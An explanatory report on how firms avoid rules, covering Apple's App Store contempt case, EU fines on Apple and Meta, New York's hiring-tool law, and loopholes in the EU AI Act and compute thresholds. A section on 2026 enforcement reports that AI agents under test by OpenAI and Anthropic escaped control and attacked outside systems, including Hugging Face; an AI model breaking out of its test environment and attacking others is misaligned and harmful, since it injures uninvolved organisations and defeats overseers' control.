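Apple's senior executives disagreed about the commission. Phil Schiller, who had sat through the trial and read the 180-page decision, wrote that "clearly I am not on team commission/fee", while the chief financial officer, Luca Maestri, wanted 27%. The chief executive, Tim Cook, broke the tie on 5 July 2023.

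The messages about the warning screen are blunter. A writer on the design team proposed the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it". A colleague suggested making the screen "even worse" by naming the developer instead of the familiar app, and Apple adopted that too. Cook asked for a line saying that Apple's privacy and security standards did not apply on the web. In court, the writer said that designers use "scary" as a term of art for attracting a user's attention, but the judge did not believe it. Apple also defended the restrictions as security measures, but it required no warning when apps sold physical goods, and it let developers use links that kept users logged in for everything except digital purchases.

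None of this came out at the first hearing, in May 2024. Alex Roman, a vice-president of finance, testified that Apple had chosen its rate on 16 January 2024, the day it announced the terms. Other witnesses said that Apple had based the rate on a consultants' study of what its services were worth. The study was dated January 2024, but the documents showed that Apple had chosen the rate in July 2023. Gonzalez Rogers called Roman's testimony a lie and the reliance on the study a sham.

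The judge had become suspicious during that hearing and ordered Apple to produce all its documents about the decision. Apple claimed legal privilege over more than a third of the relevant documents, then withdrew about 42% of those claims after a magistrate judge rejected most of a sample of them. The second hearing was not held until February 2025, and the judge who had ordered the documents concluded that "delay equaled profits".

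Some of the documents support Apple. Notes from an internal meeting three days after the 2021 injunction recorded that a commission was "ok under YGR", the judge's initials. Her trial decision had said that Apple could still charge developers a commission if they stopped using In-App Purchase, so Apple's staff had some reason to think that a commission was lawful in principle. But they had no reason to think that Apple could lawfully set it high enough to make the links useless, and their notes from June 2023 show that they were unsure whether Apple could charge one at all. They planned to develop a range of models that the judge might accept and to "start with the minimum".

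### The contempt finding and the appeals

The April 2025 order found Apple in wilful violation of the injunction and referred the company and Roman to federal prosecutors for possible criminal contempt proceedings. It also imposed six restrictions, effective immediately. The main one banned any commission on purchases made outside an app, and the others removed most of the conditions on links.

On 11 December 2025 the Ninth Circuit unanimously upheld the contempt finding. The court first considered the word "prohibit", which a standard legal dictionary defines as including "severely hinder". A charge can severely hinder an activity, just as a ban can. The judges cited an 1819 Supreme Court case in which Maryland had tried to tax a federal bank that it had no power to forbid.

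The panel relied on earlier decisions holding that a company can be in contempt for breaching an injunction's spirit, even where Apple's conditions arguably complied with the wording. Otherwise, the panel reasoned, a court would have to issue a new order against each scheme, and the company could design another scheme to fit the gaps in that order. A company has a defence if it acts in good faith on a reasonable reading of an order, but the panel found that Apple's reading was unreasonable and that it had acted in bad faith.

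Apple won on the remedy. A civil contempt sanction must compensate the victim or push the offender to comply, and the offender must be able to end it by complying. A permanent ban on all commissions neither compensated the victim nor pushed Apple to comply, since the injunction had ruled out only prohibitive ones. The Ninth Circuit told the district court to work out a permissible fee and suggested one covering the costs genuinely necessary for handling links, plus some payment for the intellectual property directly used. Apple could charge nothing until the district court approved a fee. The judges also let Apple stop developers from making their own payment buttons more prominent than Apple's.

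The Ninth Circuit paused its ruling on 6 April 2026 but lifted the pause on 28 April, because Apple had not shown that further proceedings would do it irreparable harm. On 6 May, the Supreme Court also refused to pause the ruling. By then, according to The Next Web (2026), Apple had collected no commission on these purchases for nearly a year, and Apple said the order was costing it billions of dollars.

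IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026) reported that Apple filed its petition on 21 May and that the Supreme Court agreed on 30 June to hear the case. The Court took only one of Apple's questions, on contempt, according to Mealey's *High Court Limits Review In Epic, Apple Antitrust Row To Civil Contempt* (2026). After the district court declined to wait for the Supreme Court, the justices granted a pause that lasted about 24 hours. Apple then proposed a 15% commission, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. At that rate, the developer in the example above would keep $8.00 on a linked sale, against $7.00 through Apple, and would earn more by linking as long as fewer than one customer in eight dropped out.

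The U.S. Supreme Court will hear argument in Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027, according to its *For the Session Beginning January 11, 2027* (2026). In its reply brief, Apple (2026) argues that contempt requires "clear notice of the specific conduct prohibited". Epic had pointed out that the judge could have amended the injunction to cover future commissions anyway. Apple replied that this only strengthened the case for reviewing the contempt finding, because contempt is a serious sanction. AEI, a Washington think tank, likewise stresses that contempt is a "weighty determination". Epic counters that Apple's test would lead to a "never-ending game of whack-a-mole", according to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*. Thirty-two states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft have sided with Epic, according to Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026).

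Apple's argument about notice is serious, since people shouldn't face contempt for failing to guess what a judge meant. But an amended order governs only future conduct. Apple's terms were in force for 15 months before the contempt ruling. If the worst consequence had been a better-drafted injunction, Apple would have had good reason to keep those terms in place until then and look for another gap in the new order.

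### The same dispute in Europe

Apple faced a nearly identical demand under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts specific duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. They must let developers, "free of charge", tell customers about offers elsewhere and conclude contracts with them. When the duties took effect in March 2024, Apple allowed links to outside offers, but under most of its terms developers could not give prices inside the app. It also charged a fee on purchases made within seven days after a customer followed a link, the same window as in America.

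On 23 April 2025, a week before the American contempt order, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million. It found that Apple's restrictions kept developers from making full use of other sales channels, and that Apple had not shown that the restrictions were objectively necessary and proportionate. Apple replied that the Commission was harming users' privacy and security and forcing it to give away its technology.

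Despite the words "free of charge", the Commission accepted during its investigation that Apple could charge a fee for first bringing a customer to a developer, but objected that Apple's fees went beyond that. Facing a 60-day deadline and the threat of further periodic penalties, Apple announced new terms in June 2025. They relaxed the rules on links and replaced the old fee with three smaller ones: 2% for acquiring a new customer, between 5% and 13% for store services, and a 5% technology commission. Developers paying the highest rate for store services could still owe 20% in total. Apple challenged the decision in the EU's General Court the following month.

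The Commission fined Meta €200 million on the same day, over a different duty. A gatekeeper needs users' consent to combine personal data from its services, and must offer anyone who refuses a less personalised but equivalent service. In November 2023 Meta had given European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a version with no advertising, which at first cost €9.99 a month on the web and more on phones.

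Meta could argue that nobody had to consent to the combination of their data. It could also cite the EU's highest court, which had accepted in July 2023 that a company might offer a version of its service without such data processing "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The Commission objected that a paid service is not equivalent to a free one, and that users who kept the free service had not freely consented. Meta's head of global affairs said the decision amounted to a multi-billion-dollar tariff because it forced the company to change its business model.

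Meta had added a third option in November 2024, a free version with less personalised advertising, and the fine covered only the eight months before that. The Commission continued to examine the new version. In December 2025 it announced that from January 2026 Meta would give users a clearer choice between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for more limited personalised advertising. Like Apple, Meta challenged its fine in the General Court. Cases there often last two years or more, so each firm had to change its terms well before it could expect a judgment on whether the original terms were lawful.

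### A law that let employers decide whether it applied

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the women's *impact ratio* is 30/40, or 0.75. The law does not require any particular ratio, so an employer with a poor result only has to publish it.

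The gap is in the law's definition of a tool, which covers software whose score or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrowed this to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight is therefore outside the law. An employer can also avoid the law by merely claiming to weigh them equally, since nobody has to register a tool or explain why it is exempt.

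For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had a visible audit, but the researchers could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law. An employer without a visible audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law's definition, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

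Employers who were in doubt also had a reason not to publish an audit. A published audit with a low impact ratio could help a rejected candidate bring a discrimination claim under other laws, whereas the penalty for not publishing was at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for repeat violations. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the fines could add up, but only if the city found the employer.

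New York City made little effort to find violations of Local Law 144, its law on hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached that department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

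The difference between one and 17 suggests that the definition is only part of the problem, because a closer look turned up far more to pursue even under the existing wording. A complaint system was unlikely to work well here because rejected candidates rarely know that software scored them. The notice that would tell them is one of the things an employer omits when it decides that the law does not apply.

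### A change of contract

Just before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, Facebook moved its contracts with 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from Ireland to America. The regulation covers people in the EU, but it also covers data handled by a company's European establishment, wherever the users live. It would therefore have covered these users under their old contracts. The new contracts put them outside the reach of a law with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Facebook said that it would apply the same privacy protections everywhere, but these users could no longer rely on European law to hold it to that.

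No regulator reversed the change, and it is hard to see what grounds one would have had. European lawmakers mainly wanted to protect people in Europe, whom the rules still protected.

### What ended or prolonged each episode

Evidence of intent mattered most in the American Apple case. Unlike Volkswagen's software for detecting emissions tests, Apple's terms were public from the first day, and anyone could work out that 27% plus processing costs came to more than 30%. Apple's documents showed that it had made the same calculation, which discredited its claim to have complied in good faith, but they took a long time to obtain. The European Commission did not have to prove motive to find a breach, and it penalised similar terms at almost the same time as the American ruling, about 13 months after its law took effect.

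The wording of the rules both helped and hindered enforcement. The EU's drafters had addressed price directly. The injunction did not mention commissions, which gave Apple the argument it will take to the Supreme Court in January 2027, but "prohibit" was still broad enough for judges to apply to a fee. Local Law 144's definition caused more trouble than either text because it determined who had to disclose anything, and therefore whether there would be a dispute at all.

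The size of the penalty explains only part of its effect. The European fines came to about 0.14% of each company's annual revenue. The American court's six restrictions included no fine, and the Ninth Circuit doubted that anyone could calculate Epic's loss. Yet the American order hurt Apple more, by its own account, because it stopped the commission immediately and stayed in force during most of the appeals. The earlier injunction had been suspended for more than two years, during which Apple kept collecting its usual 30%.

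## Which exemptions and categories in the EU AI Act can firms use to escape its duties?

The only important gap in New York's law on hiring tools was in its definition of a tool. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is much longer. It has several definitions, a list of exemptions and different duties for different kinds of AI, so firms have more ways to seek lighter treatment.

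The Act mostly regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An *AI system* is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Software that ranks job applicants is an example. A *general-purpose AI model* can perform a wide range of tasks, and firms build it into systems such as chatbots. Most duties fall on the *provider*, the firm that develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer*, such as an employer that uses the ranking software, has lighter duties.

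A provider's duties depend on the system's risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one, or if its use is listed in the Act's third annex, which includes education and hiring. Providers of minimal-risk systems have practically no duties.

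Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules just before most of those rules were due to apply. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and, for older systems that generate content, from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

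| What the Act covers | Main duties | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | Do not supply or use them | 2 August 2026 (2 December for a new ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images) |
| Chatbots and AI-generated content | Tell users, label deepfakes, add machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marks from older systems) |
| General-purpose models | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2026 |
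| General-purpose models with *systemic risk* | Also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Risk management, human oversight, assessment of conformity | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Much the same | 2 August 2028 |

Compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs, according to estimates cited by Yew and colleagues. A firm would save that money by escaping the Act, and the fines give it a reason to do so within the Act's wording.

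### A list of predictions

Yew and colleagues searched the Act for loopholes, much as a security tester searches software for weaknesses. They included only strategies that comply with the letter of the Act, run against its intent and would save the firm money. They sorted these strategies by how much of the Act a firm escapes. A firm can escape all of it by leaving its scope, all or part of it by using an exemption, or only the heavier duties by moving into a lighter category.

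Most of these strategies are predictions. The paper came out in June 2025, before most of the Act's duties applied and before any court had interpreted it, and Yew and colleagues say there was little avoision of the Act to document. They inferred most of the strategies from what firms and governments had done in other fields. For instance, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that did not count as genetically modified.

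Some of the precedents are failed attempts. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case. Several defendants in American patent cases argued that they were only experimenting, and lost. These precedents are good evidence that firms will try to avoid a rule, but much weaker evidence that they will succeed.

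### Leaving the Act's scope

Suppose a company outside Europe uses software to rank 1,000 job applicants for an employer in Germany and pick 20. If the company sends that list straight to the employer, the Act applies, because it covers foreign providers when their system's output "is used in the Union". To try to avoid the Act, the company could first show the list to one of its employees, who may change it and then sends the employer 20 names as a personal recommendation.

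The company can now argue that its software lacks autonomy, since nothing happens until a person acts, and so is not an AI system. It can also argue that the software's output was used abroad, since only a human decision reached Germany. Yew and colleagues call this kind of addition a human "veneer" or "wrapper". People tend to rely too much on advice from AI, so the employee may change one or two names on the list, or none. In that case the employee's review, much like the back seat in Ford's vans, helps the company avoid a rule while barely changing the product, and the few minutes' wages per list cost far less than compliance.

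The argument about autonomy looks weak, because the Act's definition lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system, and people normally make recommendations to someone who will decide. The argument about geography is somewhat better. According to the Act's preamble, the law should reach foreign systems whose output is "intended to be used in the Union", to prevent circumvention. The ranking fits that description fairly well. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and the company could still dispute whether the 20 names were the software's output or the employee's.

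A firm can also hide its AI behind conventional software instead of a person. The Act's preamble excludes "simpler traditional software systems" and systems that follow rules written solely by people from the definition of AI. A firm could use AI to label a million videos, then let European users search the labels with an ordinary keyword program. Any mistakes or biases in the labels would still reach those users. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing", because AI washing means marketing ordinary software as AI.

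The Commission's draft guidelines address part of this problem. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, they would treat several linked AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, to stop firms from escaping the rules by splitting a system up. This should cover a chain of AI tools, but it is less clear that it would cover one AI tool followed by a keyword search. The guidelines also deal only with which systems are high-risk, which matters only once a system is within the Act's scope.

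### Using an exemption

Two provisions protect research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. According to the preamble, the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

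The research exemption in Article 2(6) does not clearly exclude commercial research. A firm could therefore move engineers into a unit it calls a research laboratory, have them develop models, patent the results and publish little. The patents and the hiring would keep competitors out of the field while the Act did not apply. The firm could then release a product and accept the Act's duties. Yew and colleagues argue that this would defeat the Act's aim of a level playing field. They cite as a precedent Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules.

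The research unit would probably gain most firms little, because it mainly postpones the duties until there is a product to sell. It seems more worrying when research work ends up in products without the firm declaring it. The same team often does research and product work, and firms have used datasets collected for research in commercial products. If a firm's managers know that this is likely and prefer not to check, they get the benefit of the exemption and some of the benefit of the product. The word "sole" in the exemption ought to rule this out, but a regulator would have to trace the data or the model through the firm to prove that it had happened.

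The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or have transparency duties. Providers of open general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Open models with systemic risk do not get this exemption.

The Act does not precisely define a free and open-source licence, so a firm might claim the open-source exemption after publishing a model's parameters but withholding the safety filters that make it usable, or after releasing a model so expensive to run that hardly anyone else can use it. Critics call this "open-washing". The exemption would save the firm some documentation, but a large firm might well release such a model even without the exemption, to attract researchers or to get outside developers building on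 its designs.

### Moving to a lighter category

Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that its system is not high-risk, even if the system's use is on the high-risk list. According to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, the system must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of something a person has already done, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or does preparatory work. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

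A firm that sells hiring software cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption if the software scores each applicant's likely performance, because that is profiling. The firm could instead remove the score, sort applications into folders by whether they mention certain qualifications, and declare that this is a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives classifying documents into predefined categories as an example of such a task, so the claim has some support. But if recruiters only open one of the folders, the software has rejected everyone in the others.

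The draft guidelines make this harder. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", and authorities should read the four conditions narrowly. If the firm sells separate tools for extracting qualifications, sorting, and flagging gaps in employment, the rule on linked systems would normally apply. Freshfields notes that parts would stay outside the high-risk category only if they are genuinely separable and their functions are strictly procedural or preparatory.

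The firm must also write down its assessment before it supplies the system, and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, simplified the database entry but kept the duty to register. It also lets national authorities ask for the assessment. In New York, an employer that decided it was exempt did not have to tell anyone. A European authority will at least have a list of firms to question, although the list will omit any firm that decides its product has no high-risk use.

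Whether a system counts as high-risk depends heavily on its *intended purpose*, the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A firm could market a product to schools as an AI tutor or as a general assistant that is good at teaching. Yew and colleagues expect some firms to prefer the second description because the duties for general-purpose models are lighter than those for high-risk systems. They point out that companies already offer general-purpose products to schools, but these products really are general, so this is poor evidence of avoidance.

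For now, the new dates also weaken the incentive to escape the high-risk duties, because these do not apply to the provider of a high-risk AI tutor until December 2027, whereas the duties for general-purpose models are already enforceable. A firm that builds its own model into its own tutor cannot choose between the two sets of duties, because according to the preamble the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems.

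Firms can also try to avoid the role of provider. If a customer puts a system to a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. This gives the original provider a reason to describe the intended purpose narrowly and leave out likely high-risk uses. A school that starts grading exams with a general assistant might then owe duties it cannot perform. A provider's duties also pass to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, but a customer can adjust the system with written prompts instead of retraining it and argue that it modified nothing, even if the effect is the same.

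The Act puts models with systemic risk in a separate category, based partly on a compute threshold and partly on capability tests. A developer could try to avoid this category by choosing tests on which its model does badly.

### The first enforcement test

The first serious dispute about the Act's limits came from incidents in the summer of 2026, not from any of these strategies. AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

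The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can now demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission did not name the recipients.

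On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its panel of independent scientists to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

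Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report and the Commission's answer that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would give the companies access to the file and let them respond to preliminary findings, under rules described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

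### Two readings of the research exemption

Both incidents happened during tests, before the companies had put the models on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a firm had put an agent into service because the agent escaped from a test.

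The Act's wording favours Scannell's position. Article 2(8) explicitly exempts testing. The Act also defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the EU, "for its intended purpose", and OpenAI did not supply anyone with an agent for the purpose of breaking into Hugging Face.

An unnamed Commission official cited by Euronews read the Act differently, saying that the Commission would not enforce it during testing but that it would become enforceable if a model escaped and then affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

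This reading fits the Act's purpose well. The duties for the most advanced models explicitly cover loss of control, and the case for leaving researchers alone is much weaker once their experiment has reached people outside the laboratory. But the official's test depends on where the harm occurs, while the Act's scope depends mostly on what a provider does with a system. The closest clause covers output used in the EU, and the preamble limits it to output that someone intended to be used there.

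People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This may be the Commission's best argument, because it does not depend on claiming that an escaped agent was put into service. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks before public release too. Under the EU's code of practice, which providers can voluntarily use to show compliance, this duty covers a model's "entire" lifecycle, including development. On this view, a company that sells a model in Europe must also have tested it safely. The company could answer that the model was still exempt when it was tested, and that selling it later cannot create a duty retroactively. No court has yet decided which is right.

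Pistillo asks whether the Act covers models that a company's staff use before the public can, or that the public never gets. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo argues that supplying a system to staff in the EU counts as putting it into service, and that a general-purpose model built into such a system then counts as being on the market. But a sentence in the preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

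Pistillo concludes that internal use could bring a model under the Act unless its sole purpose is scientific research, but that testing before any internal use is arguably exempt. If that is right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's position under the Act may depend partly on whether their European staff were already using the same models for ordinary work.

### An unplanned gap

Nothing published so far shows that either company tested its agents internally in order to avoid the Act. Developers test models before release with or without a legal exemption, so there is no sign that the exemption changed what these two did. Apple's managers, by contrast, compared ways of responding to an injunction and estimated what each would cost. Scannell's explanation, that the law "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing", describes an oversight by lawmakers rather than a scheme by the companies.

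The distinction affects what lawmakers should do. If firms were exploiting the exemption, narrowing it would remove their reason to do so. If the gap is accidental, narrowing the exemption carelessly could lead developers to run fewer tests or say less about them, because they would face penalties for what happens in them. Both of these companies disclosed the incidents themselves. But the organisations that the agents attacked had not agreed to take part in an experiment. They have some protection even if the Act does not apply. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, though OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

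Firms can also come to exploit a gap that lawmakers left by accident. The more useful a model is inside the company that made it, for instance for writing code or designing its successor, the less the company loses by keeping it there and calling the work research. It would be evidence of arbitrage if a company changed its conduct to fit the legal boundary, for example by withdrawing a model from its European offices while staff elsewhere kept using it, or by relabelling a product team as a research group. California's Senate Bill 53 leaves less room for this because it explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

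## How can a compute threshold be avoided, and what could replace it?

The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 both reserve their strictest duties for the few AI models that might do very serious harm. Both laws identify these models by a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

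Computation is a proxy for capability. Developers train a language model by having it predict text and adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The errors fall fairly predictably as developers add parameters and text, which require more computation. Researchers call this pattern *scaling laws*.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also describes the proxy's practical advantages. A developer can estimate computation before training begins, when there is no model to test, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards. Training at this scale costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The article nonetheless recommends the threshold only as a first filter, partly because specific abilities improve less smoothly than average error does. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic,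 and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Where the lines are

The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The American threshold is ten times higher. California's law covers models above 10^26 FLOP, but its strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar compute threshold and a minimum training cost of $100 million, and it also covered models that learn from a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost test and the clause on learning from larger models with California's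 language. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, also match California's definition.

For many language models, a developer can estimate training computation with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 4% below the EU's threshold, and about 670 billion more tokens would push it over.

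Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved. If 10,000 chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second run for 30 days at 40% of that speed, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. At 37%, it is 9.5 × 10^24, which is under the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method that the developer believes is accurate within 30%, as long as the developer documents its assumptions. The true figure behind an honest report of 9.6 × 10^24 could be almost 1.25 × 10^25, and a developer with two defensible estimates has a reason to prefer the lower one.

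Keeping a model under the compute threshold does not guarantee that it escapes the rules, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. But developers have to notify the Commission only about models that meet the threshold, so it has to find the others without their help.

### More capability for the same count

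*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a threshold. After the paper was written, the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 that block parts of these routes. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's highest court can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

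**Fine-tuning** means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. A developer might train a model to just below the compute threshold, then give it a lot more general training and call that fine-tuning. This no longer works in the EU if the same developer does both, because the European Commission counts everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run towards the threshold.

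The rule is looser for a firm that modifies someone else's model. It normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original computation, a case that the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as exceptional. Suppose another company takes the 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP model and adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The total, 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, is over the threshold. But the original model is under it, and the addition is less than a third of the original computation, so on the ordinary reading neither company has the duties for systemic risk. The Commission could still argue that the model had changed significantly, since it calls the one-third figure only indicative.

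Pistillo and Villalobos would set the threshold at 15%. They calculate from published scaling laws that 14.4% more computation reduces a model's error by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that researchers can distinguish from noise. That is a reasonable way to find a detectable change, but a dangerous change could take much less computation. The same paper cites work in which fine-tuning with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation drastically improved performance on some tasks. A law firm's commentary in Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), likewise reports that institutions have materially changed models' capabilities with far less than a third. No percentage separates harmless adjustments from important ones very well, because the content of the extra data matters as much as the amount.

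**Distillation** trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". In experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best students matched conventionally trained models with 60% less computation. Orca was trained on outputs from ChatGPT and GPT-4, using about a tenth of ChatGPT's computation. A related method, *kickstarting*, uses existing agents to help train a new one. In one study, the new agent reached the same performance in just over a tenth of the steps. A developer could therefore train a teacher far above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student.

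The guidelines leave out the computation that went into training the teacher. They include what the teacher uses to write training data for the student, unless the data are public. With invented figures, the count looks like this:

| Step | Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a teacher with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | No |
| Have the teacher write 1 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes, unless the text is public |
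| Train a student with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |
| **Total for the student** | **9.2 × 10^24 FLOP** | |

The student model is under the compute threshold, although its teacher is twelve times over it. The rule on generated data still limits this route somewhat, because it counts the compute used to generate discarded text. If the teacher generated ten drafts for every one the developer kept, generating them would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone would put the student over the threshold.

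The developer could get back under the threshold by publishing the synthetic text. The European Commission excludes public synthetic data from the compute count because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. This makes sense for text that others put online, but a developer knows which text its own model wrote. Publishing it would, however, help competitors.

The Commission might also try to regulate the teacher model directly, on the grounds that it is used for internal processes essential to a product offered to others. The Commission's guidelines do not say whether training a student model counts as such a process.

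Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering every distilled model whose teacher model is above the threshold, or else making the threshold ten times lower for distilled models. The first proposal is better targeted, because the second would also cover models whose teachers are below the threshold. New York, by contrast, has dropped its clause on distilled models.

**Model expansion** starts with a small trained model, adds untrained parameters and trains the enlarged version. It saves between 20% and 76% of the computation needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch. The guidelines require developers to include the computation behind any existing parameters they build on, so a developer cannot leave out the first stage, but the total is still lower. If a model would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch and expansion halves that, the developer can honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

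Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models too, to between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU. But expansion is only one of many techniques that make training more efficient, and a law cannot have a separate threshold for each. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling the computation every nine months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 6 × 10^23 three years later.

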